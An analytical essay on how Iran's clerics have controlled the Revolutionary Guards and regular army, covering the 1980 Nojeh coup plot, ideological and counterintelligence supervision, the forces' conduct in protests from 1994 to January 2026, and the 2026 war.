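Armed bands calling themselves *pasdars*, or guards, formed during the revolution and attached themselves to clerics, politicians and left-wing parties. On 5 May 1979 Khomeini established the Revolutionary Guards by decree, bringing many of these bands together. Golkar (2019) writes in *Civil-Military Relations and Regime Survival in Iran* that the aim was to check the regular army. Schahgaldian adds that Khomeini wanted to curb rivalries among his own followers, restrain his left-wing allies and have a police force he could trust.

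The Guards grew from about 4,000 men that month to 25,000 by mid-1980 and 350,000 by 1986. Early on, some took up positions at army garrison exits to stop units from leaving without Khomeini's permission.

In principle the regular army defends the country's territory and the Guards defend the regime, but the two forces never kept strictly to these roles. Several thousand Guards fought Kurdish rebels in the autumn of 1979 with the army's support. By August 1980 army instructors were training the Guards, even though the Guards were meant to oppose the army.

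### The Nojeh plot

The Nojeh plot is the best-documented coup attempt in any of the four countries. Gasiorowski interviewed five of its leaders at length and cross-checked their accounts. The leaders had reason to make their plan sound formidable, but they also admitted embarrassing things.

Shahpour Bakhtiar, the Shah's last prime minister, led the plot from Paris with money from Iraq. Muhammad Baqir Bani-Amiri, a retired colonel of the gendarmerie, organised the military side inside Iran. Bakhtiar had falsely told him that the United States supported the operation, so he assumed the money was American. By July 1980 they had recruited 700 to 750 serving and retired military and police personnel and 300 to 400 civilians.

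On the night of 9–10 July, about 300 paratroopers were to seize the Nojeh air base near Hamadan. Some 50 pilots would then take its fighter-bombers and attack Khomeini's home, the Guards' bases and other targets at dawn. One aircraft would break the sound barrier over Tehran to signal commandos to capture the television station and army units to occupy the city. Bakhtiar would return within days, and Iranians would later vote on a new form of government.

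The plotters had recruited members of the intelligence services responsible for catching them. Two military intelligence officers used personnel files to screen recruits, and two members of the Guards' intelligence branch reported on the government's investigations. According to Bani-Amiri, Iran's leaders kept all air force planes unarmed as a precaution against coups. The two military intelligence officers exaggerated the danger from Iraq until their superiors agreed to arm the planes at Nojeh.

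At about 10 p.m. a small group of Guards set up a checkpoint near the base and began arresting paratroopers as they arrived. The pilots waited at a teahouse for guides who never came, then drove back to Tehran. The plotters in Tehran did not act because the signal from the air never came.

Iranian officials said a pilot confessed to Khamenei early on 9 July and a non-commissioned officer informed a revolutionary committee a few hours later. The surviving leaders blame two colleagues who called Paris that evening and revealed the time and place. Two confidential sources told Gasiorowski that an Israeli intelligence officer then passed the information to Tehran.

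Gasiorowski doubts both accounts. If a pilot had confessed in the morning, the authorities would have had at least twelve hours to prepare more than a checkpoint. The calls to Paris came only about three hours before the first arrests, which left very little time for a message to reach Tehran through Israel. But one of the air force generals in the plot testified at his trial that the authorities had arrested at least one pilot at the Tehran park where the pilots assembled, which could not have happened if the plot had leaked only in the evening. The survivors deny the arrest, and a defendant's testimony in such a court is weak evidence, but a confession followed by a disorganised response seems the more likely explanation. In neither account did the clerics who were then supervising the army help uncover the plot.

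Schahgaldian's interviewees recalled officers discussing the operation in Paris cafés, and the regime claimed to have tracked it for weeks. Gasiorowski thinks much of this gossip concerned a separate exile plot. The regime did not arrest the operation's leaders before 9 July, although they were at their Tehran headquarters almost continuously until then.

The authorities eventually arrested 284 participants and executed 144 after perfunctory trials. Most of the plotters escaped, partly because they had organised themselves in cells. The authorities also detained many innocent soldiers, including about 250 officers and non-commissioned officers in the armoured division at Ahvaz, near the Iraqi border. Another 2,000 to 4,000 military personnel lost their posts in the following months.

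### The cost when Iraq invaded

Iraq attacked in September 1980 and advanced well into Iranian territory. Gasiorowski argues that Iran would almost certainly have stopped the advance sooner without the arrests and dismissals that followed the plot, because the air force and the Ahvaz division played almost no part in the first weeks. Schahgaldian, however, writes that the air force performed impressively in the earliest days. Gasiorowski's case is stronger for the Ahvaz division, which had lost hundreds of leaders to prison that summer.

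The army had many other problems. The new government halved the length of conscription to 12 months and failed to enforce it. It also cancelled or froze weapons contracts and expelled the foreign technicians who maintained the Shah's equipment. A Western embargo during the hostage crisis at the American embassy then cut off spare parts. According to a July 1980 Iraqi intelligence report cited by Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, only five of about forty F-14 fighters at Isfahan were serviceable. The Iraqis may have underestimated the number, but the loss of technicians and parts would explain grounded aircraft better than the arrest of pilots would.

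The navy was the least purged service and kept its superiority over much of the Gulf early in the war with Iraq. Its success is weak evidence that the purge ruined the other services, because the Shah had equipped the navy far better than Iraq's.

The regime soon wanted to bring back some of the men it had purged or imprisoned. It released many of the imprisoned Nojeh pilots on condition that they fight. The official in charge of the investigation later said that 51 participants had been freed this way, some of whom the authorities rearrested. By the summer of 1983, about 3,000 retired officers had reportedly returned to service.

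Talmadge argues more broadly that measures against coups reduce an army's fighting power. Rulers who fear coups promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, both centralize and divide command, and stop units from sharing information. As a result, an army may not learn to coordinate tanks, infantry and artillery, even if its soldiers are brave and well armed. Iran's clerics did all four, and so did Saddam Hussein for most of the war, which helps explain the long stalemate. In 1986 Saddam began to relax these controls over his Republican Guard, whose units won a series of quick battles in 1988.

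The purge was part of a longer pattern of political control over Iran's army. The Shah had also promoted officers for loyalty, and he stopped his service chiefs from dealing directly with one another. But he allowed American-organised training, and Talmadge finds that units from his army fought noticeably better in the early battles of the Iran-Iraq War than the new revolutionary forces. If so, the purge had not destroyed the army's skills by 1980, which supports Rose's argument. The greater damage probably came later, as the trained men left and the regime did not replace the training.

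Fear of a coup cannot fully explain why the clerics gave the army poor training, because they trusted the Revolutionary Guards more but trained them little better. The clerics also seem to have believed that faith mattered more than tactics.

### The purge, the war and loyalty

The purge removed the senior officers best placed to organise a coup, but it did not prevent a coup attempt in July 1980. Most of the prewar dismissals had taken place by then, and they may have helped the plotters find recruits, since officers who had lost their careers had less to lose by rebelling. Schahgaldian reports that purged officers from the Shah's Imperial Guard took part.

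After the Nojeh plot, according to Gasiorowski, the moderate opposition never again posed a serious threat. The CIA's wartime assessment, *The Iranian Armed Forces*, credited informers and political officers with leaving the army unable to threaten the regime. But Iraq invaded so soon after the second wave of dismissals that the effects of the war and the purge are hard to separate. The war sent the army to the border, far from Tehran, and gave officers who disliked the clerics a reason to serve, since the country was under attack. Schahgaldian found that some purged men returned out of patriotism and others because they were unemployed and had families to support.

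The war also divided the plotters. Bakhtiar stayed close to Iraq and wanted Bani-Amiri to base a new group of officers there. Bani-Amiri refused, and in 1982 he broke with Bakhtiar.

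## Iran: clerical representatives, ideological offices and counterintelligence

The purges after 1979 removed officers whom Iran's clerics already distrusted. To control the officers who stayed and those who joined later, the clerics set up permanent offices in every force. Commanders in the Revolutionary Guards and the regular army work beside an ideological office and a counterintelligence office that do not take orders from them. Golkar describes the system as it stood in 2019, thirty years after Ali Khamenei became Supreme Leader.

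### Three lines to one man

The chain of command runs from the Supreme Leader through the General Staff and the head of each force to its units. The president and the defence minister are outside this chain, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Explainer: the Iranian Armed Forces* (2025), and Khamenei sometimes gave orders directly to the service chiefs. His Military Bureau kept him in touch with the generals. By 2019 Muhammad Shirazi, a general, had run it for more than 25 years. His brother Ali, a cleric, represented Khamenei in the Qods Force, the Guards' branch for operations abroad. The family's ties to Khamenei predated the revolution.

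The Ideological-Political Organization in each force teaches doctrine, spreads propaganda and judges whether personnel are ideologically fit. Each force also has a counterintelligence body, the Organization for the Protection of Intelligence, whose officers look for spies, corruption and dissent. Only the Supreme Leader can dismiss its head. According to the Government of Canada's *The evolving role and limitations of Iran's security apparatus*, the Guards' counterintelligence body is independent of the Guards and has developed its own political role.

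| Level | Command | Ideology | Counterintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Leader's headquarters | Military Bureau | Ideological-Political Office | Office for the Protection of Intelligence |
| Its head in 2019 | Muhammad Shirazi, a general | Ali Saidi, a cleric | Gholam Hossein Ramazani, a cleric |
| Revolutionary Guards | Commander | Supreme Leader's representative | Head of the Guards' counterintelligence |
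| Regular army | Commander | Cleric whom the Supreme Leader appoints | Head of the army's counterintelligence |

The charters of both forces require all three bodies at every level down to the platoon. On paper, this goes further than North Korea's system, which has political instructors down to the company and security officers only down to the battalion. Iran's two forces had about 530,000 troops in 2018. If they all served in platoons of 30, it would take about 35,000 people to give each platoon one person from the ideological office and one from counterintelligence, so most of those at platoon level probably do the job part-time.

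Two more bodies watch the officers, though neither is much of a check on a disloyal commander. The Inspection Bureau investigates mismanagement and misconduct, but it answers to the commanders. The Commanders' Bureau, which Khamenei created in 2002, monitors senior commanders by asking them to assess their own forces.

### The Supreme Leader's representative

Khamenei's claim to obedience rested on *velayat-e faqih* (guardianship of the jurist), the doctrine that a senior cleric should govern. Instructors in the armed forces teach it in steps, beginning with proofs that God exists and that people need prophets. They then present Islam as the most complete religion and the Shia imams as Muhammad's rightful successors. Shia Muslims in Iran believe that the twelfth imam is in hiding and will return. The instructors say that until then a qualified cleric must act for him in government as well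 as in religion, and in Khamenei's time they taught that Khamenei was that cleric.

An officer who accepts every step will consider disobeying the Supreme Leader a sin as well as a breach of discipline. But even believers can dispute the step from religion to government, and many Shia accept the clerics' authority only in spiritual matters. According to Golkar, Iran's seminaries have been returning to an older view that no government is legitimate while the imam is hidden.

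Ordinary Shia believers choose a senior cleric whose rulings they follow. Members of the Guards officially have this choice too, but the ideological offices answered religious questions only with Khamenei's opinions. They treated a Guard who followed anyone else as ideologically unfit, which ruled out promotion.

The representative's powers come from the Guards' statute of September 1982, available in English as Iran Data Portal's *Constitution of the Revolutionary Guards* (1982). They vary with the kind of decision:

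- **A commander's decision.** The representative may review it against religious law and the Leader's guidance. If he finds a violation, the officers responsible must reconsider.
- **A resolution of the Guards' Supreme Council**, the senior officers' weekly meeting. The representative may veto it.
- **A senior appointment.** The deputy commander, the chief of staff and the heads of staff units need confirmation from the Leader or the representative.

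The representative does not share command, so he is not a commissar. The chain of command runs from the Leader to the Guards' commander, then to regional, district and base commanders, with no cleric below the Leader. Unlike North Korea's rules for commissars, the statute does not require his signature on military orders. He could still object to almost anything by invoking the Leader's guidance, much as a North Korean commissar can invoke the party's line. A commander who reconsidered an order after such an objection and then reissued it would be taking a risk.

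In 1982 the office was still optional, and the statute repeatedly adds "should he exist" when it mentions the representative. The commander was then responsible for ideological teaching and propaganda, although the representative could take them over with the Leader's agreement. Khamenei later moved the political, public affairs and propaganda bureaus into the representative's office. He also had his representative purge Guards who seemed insufficiently loyal or who supported Hossein Ali Montazeri, the cleric who had once been Khomeini's chosen successor.

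The Guards did not always defer to their clerical instructors. Abdullah Nouri, whom Khomeini appointed as his representative in 1989, complained that everyone in the force considered himself a *mujtahid*, a cleric qualified to interpret religious law.

### A Guards colonel seeks promotion

A Guards colonel needs the approval of all three lines to become a second brigadier general, the lowest rank of general. The Guards' commander can grant that rank, but only the Supreme Leader can approve higher ranks.

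The Revolutionary Guards' employment law requires a central selection board to confirm the qualifications of every career recruit. The Guards' commander, the Supreme Leader's representative and the head of counterintelligence each sit on the board or send a deputy. The law's Iranian date falls in October 1991, although Iran Data Portal's English translation, *Revolutionary Guards Employment Law*, gives the year as 1992.

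A colonel's promotion starts in the chain of command. The colonel must already hold a higher post or receive one at the same time, and the law forbids creating a post just to promote someone. For staff posts, the 1982 statute requires a recommendation from the commander. An evaluation commission then scores the colonel's record on competence, discipline, fitness, dangerous missions, Islamic conduct, political reliability and results in doctrine courses. A low score delays promotion by at least six months, and a high one can add up to a year of seniority. The law requires at least five years as a colonel. Golkar says colonels usually wait three years, possibly because the rules changed later.

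The colonel also cannot be promoted, however good a soldier he is, without a certificate of ideological fitness from a bureau in the representative's office. Since 2010 the Guards have assessed their personnel under twelve headings. The assessors ask whether an officer's wife and children observe the veil, whether his parents are religious, whether he owns only simple appliances and whether he mixes with the rich. Only one heading concerns physical and military readiness, and it covers fitness, self-defence and counterintelligence but not skill in leading troops. Another gives credit for avoiding flattery, although officers who show devotion to the Supreme Leader are promoted faster.

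Finally, the counterintelligence body reviews the colonel as a security risk. Its officers have summoned personnel for wearing short sleeves or blue jeans, so the review can extend well into private life. A law professor at the Guards' ideological college writes in *Investigating and invading the privacy of employees of armed forces* that religious sources prohibit such intrusion but that protecting the forces sometimes makes it necessary.

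Three reviews are much better than one only if they check different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a disloyal officer. If the reviews are independent, all three will miss one such officer in eight. But if they all rely on attendance at mosque and government rallies, an officer who feigns loyalty there will pass all three, and up to half of disloyal officers may go undetected. Golkar reports considerable overlap between the bodies, so the second case is probably closer to the truth.

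### When the lines disagree

A commander cannot dismiss the heads of the other two lines, because the Supreme Leader appoints both. If one of them refuses to approve an officer, the commander must persuade him or appeal to the Leader. Either office can also hurt an officer by taking a long time to approve him. Parviz Fatah left the Guards to become energy minister under President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who later fell out with Khamenei. Counterintelligence officers feared that Fatah was more loyal to Ahmadinejad than to Khamenei, and approved his return only after years of inquiry.

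In 1986 Khomeini removed Ali Saidi, the cleric who had run the Guards' counterintelligence since 1983. Mohsen Rezaei, the Guards' commander, had clashed with Saidi and asked for his removal. On Rezaei's advice, Khomeini replaced Saidi with Ahmad Vahidi, a senior intelligence official. Golkar mentions the case alongside later reports of disputes over officers' clearances but does not say exactly what Rezaei and Saidi had argued about.

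Khomeini sided with the commander, perhaps because Iran was then in the sixth year of its war with Iraq. He let him remove the man watching the commander's activities and suggest a replacement. After that, counterintelligence officers in the Guards could no longer assume that the Leader would protect them from a commander he needed.

Saidi returned to the post in 1989, the year Khamenei became Supreme Leader, and stayed until 1993, while Rezaei was still the Guards' commander. From 2006 to 2017, Saidi was Khamenei's representative in the Guards. The counterintelligence line is therefore independent of commanders only as far as the Supreme Leader at the time wants it to be.

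### The regular army

A colonel in the regular army faces the same three kinds of review. Article 14 of the army law gives the army's Ideological-Political Organization its formal powers, which cover religious and political teaching, publications, public relations and supervision of Islamic principles. Hassan-Yari calls it the most influential unit in the army and thinks its unwritten task is to intervene in any matter on the Supreme Leader's behalf. The navy's commander said in 2018 that nobody in the army could receive a post or a promotion without attending the organization's classes.

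An army colonel usually waits four years for promotion to second brigadier general, a year longer than a colonel in the Guards. Nearly half of the army's personnel retire as colonels, according to Golkar, while many Guards retire as second brigadier generals. An officer whom Khamenei trusted could rise much faster. In 2010 he promoted Farzad Ismaili by two ranks, from colonel to brigadier general, and put him in charge of the army's air defences. Golkar presents this as a reward for loyalty, though Ismaili may also have been good at the job.

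Article 16 of the same law requires the head of the army's counterintelligence to promptly report any suspicion of a coup to the attorney general and to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the army's rival. North Korea has no equally clear link between watching an army and preparing another force to fight it. A duty to report would not have helped with the two intelligence officers who joined the Nojeh plot.

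### Instructors and political guides

Few armies assign as many people to political teaching as the Guards. In April 2018 an Iranian news agency reported that more than 9,000 instructors were teaching doctrine in the Guards, about one for every 20 troops, compared with about one for every 120 in a North Korean company. These ratios exaggerate the difference, because some of the Iranian instructors are part-time clerics, and the instructors also teach conscripts, families and the Basij, the Guards' civilian militia.

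The Guards also have "political guides", who explain government policy, answer doubts and monitor the people around them. The network began in 1997. The ideological office counted more than 8,000 guides in 2008, and Golkar gives totals of 12,000 for 2011 and 14,000 for 2013. The later figures are less certain, because he cites only a news report from May 2008 for all three.

After the disputed presidential election of 2009, each guide had to watch and support a group of 20 to 50 Guards. Even at 20 people each, 12,000 guides would have covered 240,000, but the Guards had only about 180,000 troops. Many guides probably worked with the Basij, unless the totals are inflated.

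The guides' two jobs conflict. A Guard who wonders why Iran does not give up its nuclear programme to end sanctions is supposed to ask his guide, but the guide is also supposed to notice who has doubts. A careful Guard will therefore keep such questions to himself, and the guides are likely to hear mainly from people who already agree with them.

Doctrine's share of instruction in the Guards and Basij rose from about 20 per cent in 2002–03 to 30 per cent in 2008–09. The head of the Guards' Imam Hussein University later said that more than half of the teaching covered religious, spiritual and political subjects. He may have been describing a different set of courses, so the overall rise may be less steep than it looks.

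Until 2009 Guards took a month-long refresher course every three years. Since then they have taken a ten-day course every year, which adds up to the same number of days. The shorter gaps may help them remember what they learned. Instructors have also replaced some lectures with discussion to make sure that students absorb the lesson.

The Guards' lessons largely leave out patriotism. Khamenei and the clerics whose books the Guards study considered love of country a lesser value than religious duty. Students learn instead to do their duty whatever the outcome, following the example of Hussein, the third imam, who fought a battle he knew he would lose. Soldiers with this belief might keep obeying a government that looks certain to fall, when purely self-interested officers would change sides.

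### Whether the teaching works

According to Golkar, scholars of the Guards agree that indoctrination has worked better there than in the regular army. He also cites studies that found much stronger loyalty to the Supreme Leader among Guards than among Iranians in general. But any of several other factors could produce the same difference without indoctrination. The Guards recruit people who are already religious, and they provide better housing and health care than the regular army, and slightly higher pay. Members whose careers depend on seeming loyal also have good reason to tell researchers that they are.

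The best-known evidence against the teaching's effectiveness comes from the presidential election of May 1997. Mohammad Khatami, a reformist, won 69 per cent of the vote against a conservative whom the Guards' senior officers and ideological offices had backed. By some accounts, Khatami's share among the Guards themselves was about 73 per cent. Golkar took this figure from Eisenstadt's *The Security Forces of the Islamic Republic* (2009), which attributes it to "credible post-election press reports" without naming any.

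It is not clear how anyone could have known how the Guards voted. In a secret ballot nobody records a voter's job, and an estimate from ballot boxes near bases would include other people. Conscripts could also distort the result. Eisenstadt notes that the Guards had relied increasingly on them over the previous two decades. If, for example, conscripts cast half the Guards' votes and 85 per cent of them chose Khatami, an overall figure of 73 per cent would mean that only 61 per cent of career Guards voted for him, well below the national result.

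The figure is too weakly sourced to show that the Guards were more reformist than the public. More plausibly, many of them voted for Khatami, since the leadership behaved as if they had. But voting for him did not necessarily mean they would disobey orders, and the Guards as an organisation helped Khamenei block President Khatami's reforms.

The Guards' leaders responded to the vote with more teaching and tighter recruitment. In 2001 Saidi became deputy head of the ideological office and greatly expanded its training. Recruiters turned to the Basij, and from 2010 the Guards preferred conscripts who were already active Basij members. An officer in charge of staffing in Khuzestan province said that these members made up more than 70 per cent of the Guards' draftees, and all of them in big cities. For career posts, recruiters began to favour candidates with a parent in the Guards or a relative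 who had died in war. The ideological office helps to nominate these candidates.

Golkar finds that the recruits of the 2000s were more zealous than those of the 1990s. Recruitment and teaching changed in the same years, so nobody can tell how much the teaching contributed. The leadership's effort to find believers in advance suggests that it did not fully trust its courses to produce them. Selection has limits too, because some people join the Basij for a salary or a scholarship.

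The regular army is a better test of what ideological teaching does by itself, because its conscripts are the young men the Guards did not want. After the 2009 election, its commander, Ataollah Salehi, found pictures of the opposition leaders Mir Hossein Mousavi and Mehdi Karrubi in some soldiers' rooms. Rather than confront the soldiers, he asked the ideological office to educate them until they took the pictures down themselves. The army had by then been teaching Islamic doctrine for three decades, although each conscript had heard only a year or two of it. The pictures also suggest that surveillance was less thorough than the stories about short sleeves imply.

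### Clerics who became security men

Iran's clerical supervisors train in seminaries and have a profession outside the armed forces, whereas political officers in North Korea and Vietnam mostly make their careers inside the army. In principle, this should make the clerics harder for officers to pressure or win over.

In practice, many of them are hardly outsiders, because they depend on the force they supervise for their training and salaries. The clerics in the ideological offices come mainly from a clerical brigade and a clerical branch of the Basij, both subordinate to the Guards. The head of these two organisations claimed 150,000 members. A centre at the Guards' ideological college trains about 500 clerics a year for service in the force. Young seminarians are keen to join because the work has status and pays better than other state jobs.

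Officers do much of the ideological work. According to one Guards colonel, clerics make up only 40 per cent of the political guides. Generals have headed the bureau that issues certificates of ideological fitness, the public affairs bureau and the Political Bureau, which Golkar calls the most important part of the representative's office. The three lines are formally separate, but their members have similar careers and often the same employer.

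Clerics have also moved into counterintelligence. Ramazani ran counterintelligence in the police and then, from 2006 to 2009, in the Guards. In 2017 Khamenei put him in charge of counterintelligence for all the armed forces, a post that three generals from the regular army had held since 1989. Saidi moved the other way, from counterintelligence to ideological work. Clerics with counterintelligence experience know what to look for. But the ideological and counterintelligence organizations are supposed to check each other, and a cleric who has worked in both may be slow to expose former colleagues. North Korea has the same problem when it moves officials between the General Political Bureau and the Military Security Command.

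By 2019 Saidi was running the ideological office for all the armed forces, and his former deputy, Abdollah Haji Sadeqi, was the Supreme Leader's representative in the Guards. Khamenei had appointed both men, as well as Ramazani. After Khamenei died in February 2026, his successor gained the power to keep or replace the heads of all three lines.

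## Iran: the forces under protest, war and succession, 1994 to 2026

In August 1994, five years after Ali Khamenei became Supreme Leader, troops near Qazvin reportedly refused to put down a riot. In January 2026 the Revolutionary Guards, the police and the Basij militia killed thousands of protesters, mostly within a few days. Supervision by clerics and counterintelligence officers can explain only part of the difference, because after Qazvin Iran's rulers also became more careful about which forces they sent against crowds.

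### Qazvin, 1994

The riots began on 3 August, after parliament voted down a bill to separate Qazvin from Zanjan province. Eisenstadt's *Iran's Islamic Revolution* (2011) reports that army and Guards units stationed nearby disobeyed orders to suppress them, apparently because the men would not turn their weapons on Iranians. The government flew in anti-riot units of Guards and Basij from elsewhere. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Chronology of Events August 1994-February 1995* (1995) gives reported death tolls ranging from four to at least 30. *Information on an August 1994 demonstration which turned violent* reports that an exiled opposition group claimed 50 deaths.

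A letter that four senior officers sent to Iran's leaders in mid-August gives some support to the account of the refusal. According to the Canadian chronology, they wrote that the army had been reluctant to use force at Qazvin and that the government should not expect it to do so in future. They suggested that Khamenei use the volunteer militia instead. Haeri (1994), in *Iranian officers warn clergy over oppression*, identifies the four as an air force general, a colonel of airborne troops and two Guards generals, one of whom commanded a province's police. A spokesman for an opposition party confirmed only that the officers were "known and active". He was not a neutral witness, since the officers had defended his party's leader.

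Reluctant troops may still obey orders, and none of these accounts identifies the units or describes what happened to their commanders. The airlift suggests that local troops were unwilling, although the government might also have wanted men with riot training. If Eisenstadt is right, the clerics and counterintelligence officers in those units could not make the troops obey, and the Guards were no more reliable than the army.

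The government responded much as the four officers had suggested. In November parliament passed a bill protecting law enforcement officers from prosecution if they fired during armed unrest. By 1999, Eisenstadt writes, the police dealt with unrest first and the Basij backed them up. If they needed reinforcement, the Guards could send special units and then ground forces, and the regular army was the last resort.

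### The commanders' letter of 1999

In July 1999 an attack on student dormitories at Tehran University led to several days of protests. Twenty-four Guards commanders wrote to President Khatami, complaining that he cared more about the dormitories than about insults to the Supreme Leader. They ended the letter, translated in Iran Data Portal's *IRGC Commanders’ Letter to Khatami*, by warning that their patience was over and that they would no longer tolerate his inaction. Eisenstadt calls this an unprecedented threat of a coup.

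The letter more likely dates from 12 July, the date in the Los Angeles Times' *Hard-Line Desperation in Iran*, than from 9 July, the date in Iran Data Portal. The commanders mention several days of disorder, and 9 July was about the time of the attack. The public learned of the letter on 19 July, when the conservative newspaper Kayhan printed it, according to The Iranian's *Letter from the Revolutionary Guards commanders* (1999).

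Iran's elected president is outside the military chain of command, so the commanders were not disobeying an order when they threatened him. They made the threat in the name of the Supreme Leader, whom they were bound to obey. The Guards' clerical supervisors also worked for the Supreme Leader, so they had little reason to object. But the Guards were still meddling in politics, which Khomeini had forbidden.

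The police and the Basij ended the riots, so the commanders never had to act on their threat. Eisenstadt thinks it is unclear whether a coup would have succeeded, because the troops were politically divided. Khatami's culture ministry began proceedings against three newspapers for printing a "top secret" document, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Reformists Target Media Hard-Liners*. Signing the letter did not hurt the careers of its best-known signatories. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, who later boasted of beating students with a baton, became head of the police the following year, and Mohammad Ali Jafari became commander of the Guards in 2007.

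### The reserve that stayed in barracks

During the protests after the disputed 2009 presidential election, the Basij and a vigilante group, Ansar-e Hezbollah, led the crackdown with police support. Senior Guards officers directed the operation but kept their own units in reserve.

Eisenstadt argues that in 2009 the government relied on beatings, mass arrests and torture rather than overwhelming force partly because it feared that some of its men would refuse to use such force or change sides. The forces' obedience that year is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks, since the government avoided giving the order they were most likely to refuse. The members of most units on the streets also came from poorer and more religious families than the protesters did.

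The government held back its best troops for another decade. In the protests of 2019, security forces killed an estimated 1,500 people within days. The Critical Threats Project's *Iran's Reserve of Last Resort* (2020) found that even in this crackdown, the most severe since the revolution, the government seemed reluctant to use the Guards' ground forces.

Leaked documents suggest that the Guards had more trouble in 2022, when the death of a young woman, Mahsa Amini, set off months of protests. According to Atlas News' *Iran Thwarted 2022 IRGC Attack on Supreme Leader*, several thousand Guards fighters refused to act against the public. The documents also describe a meeting in January 2023 at which Abdollah Haji Sadeqi, Khamenei's representative in the Guards, told the Leader that morale had fallen. Nobody has verified the leak. If it is genuine, the clerical line had failed to prevent the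 refusals but was passing bad news to Khamenei.

### The killings of January 2026

The next protests began on 28 December 2025 among Tehran merchants angry about inflation and the falling currency. By 3 January the Guards and the police had killed at least 28 people, with weapons including rifles and shotguns, according to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The protests spread to all 31 provinces and peaked on 8 January, when the government cut off the internet and telephones.

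The evidence about orders is thin. In a Media Line report published by The Jerusalem Post, a member of the Guards said through an intermediary that there had been orders to shoot to kill. Witnesses are clearer about who fired. On 10 January, Guards and other armed units fired from several directions at a crowd near the courthouse in the town of Nourabad, according to Iran International, a London-based broadcaster. In Iran Human Rights' *Witness Accounts*, people in Rasht described armed Basij members aged 14 or 15 and men speaking Arabic. The Arabic speakers may have been foreign militiamen. FDD's Long War Journal's *Tehran regime fears defections as Iran’s nationwide movement defies containment* (2026) reports that the government deployed more than 800 fighters from Lebanese Hezbollah and Iraqi militias.

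Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of about ten. Naharnet's *Iran Guards chief says 'finger on trigger', warns US against 'miscalculations'* gives the government's figure. The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026) gives the count by HRANA, a human rights news agency registered in the United States. Iran International (2026) reports the estimates by Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran.

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
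|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Includes 2,427 "martyrs", its term for security forces and innocent bystanders |
| HRANA, 28 January | 6,221 | Confirmed deaths, 5,858 of them protesters; another 17,091 under investigation |
| Mai Sato | 5,000 or more | Civilians; perhaps 20,000 or more, according to doctors in Iran |
| Iran International | At least 12,000 | Protesters |
| Human rights groups cited by The Jerusalem Post | Over 30,000 | Deaths over two days |

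HRANA's confirmed count is the safest minimum because the blackout made every larger figure hard to check. The total would be 23,312 if HRANA confirmed all the deaths it was still investigating. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that security forces had killed people, including at least 221 children, on a massive scale in every province (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

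### Who refused

Documented refusals are rare. The Guards member who described the shoot-to-kill orders said he had stayed away from work since 8 January because of depression. A police officer in Tehran said that many of his colleagues were close to psychological collapse, but did not say that they had disobeyed. The Algemeiner's *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat* cites a Kurdish rights group's report of "dozens" of arrests, apparently of security personnel, but arrests alone do not show that anyone had refused an order.

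Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, had claimed that 50,000 military and security personnel had pledged loyalty to him. When he called for protests on 8 and 9 January, the forces fired on the crowds anyway. Some of the 50,000 may have stayed home, but there is no sign that they protected anyone.

Clerics and counterintelligence officers both seem to have been active. The Media Line reported that clerics held long sessions for middle-ranking Guards in which they called protesters enemies of God. According to unconfirmed reports, the Guards' counterintelligence body secretly told commanders to arrest anyone who refused an order. On 9 January the Guards' Intelligence Organization, a separate body that mainly watches the public, threatened to try military personnel for "defiance, desertion, or disobedience", but it later deleted the threat. Guards leaders may have been responding to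 refusals or only trying to prevent them.

The regular army again avoided being ordered to fire on protesters. It guarded important sites, which freed the Guards to confront the protesters, and its commander, Amir Hatami, threatened to crush them. Good Authority's *Why Iran’s conscript army didn’t side with protesters* (2026) describes research covering more than 36,000 protest events between 1997 and 2015, in which conscript armies were as likely as volunteer armies to use violent repression. This casts doubt on many outsiders' expectation that conscripts will side with a crowd. Iran's conscripts might therefore have fired if ordered to, but their rulers still seem hesitant to test this.

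### War without the Supreme Leader

The forces lost several of their leaders in the wars of 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 Israel killed Hossein Salami, the Guards' commander, and other senior officers during a twelve-day war. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States struck an underground shelter in central Tehran where Khamenei was meeting security officials. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reports that the strike killed Khamenei, the chief of the General Staff, the defence minister and Salami's successor, Mohammad Pakpour. An Israeli strike in March killed the head of the Basij.

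A few weeks earlier, a military analyst in Tehran had told The Media Line that foreign intervention or Khamenei's death could quickly affect the cohesion of the armed forces. Both happened, but the regime survived, and on 18 March the American director of national intelligence called it "intact but largely degraded" (Williams 2026, *From Faraja to Sepah*). *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards in the 1980s, wore his Guards uniform as he continued to insist that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington met Iran's conditions.

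Large defections seem unlikely given this record, but the evidence is indirect and cannot rule out desertion by individuals or small units.

It is harder to tell whether the clerical and counterintelligence lines kept working during the war. Both had reported to Khamenei, and Iran did not announce his successor until 9 March, nine days after his death. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) profiles six men at the centre of decision-making since then, none of whom is a clerical representative or a head of counterintelligence. This suggests that the supervisors have less influence than the commanders, though they may still be doing their ordinary work.

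The forces had several reasons to hold together without supervision. Jafari had decentralised the Guards' ground forces years earlier to fight an American invasion as guerrillas, so local units probably needed fewer orders from Tehran. A foreign attack also gave soldiers who disliked the clerics a reason to serve, as it had in 1980. The UN mission found that American missiles hit a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Men who had fired on crowds in January could also expect little mercy from a new government.

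### What the strikes say about counterintelligence

Israel's success in June 2025 showed how deeply its intelligence services had penetrated Iran. The Guards responded with arrests, and said they had detained 735 people linked to "anti-security networks" between June and late December (CGTN, 2026). Two months later Iran's enemies still knew where to find Khamenei. Either the arrests missed the most important agents, or the information came from intercepted messages and other surveillance, which vetting would not have stopped.

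An organisation can be good at preventing coups and bad at catching spies, because a coup needs many disloyal people and a leak needs only one. If 1,000 people know something about the Leader's movements, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If a coup needed nine particular officers from the same group, the chance that all nine were disloyal would be almost zero.

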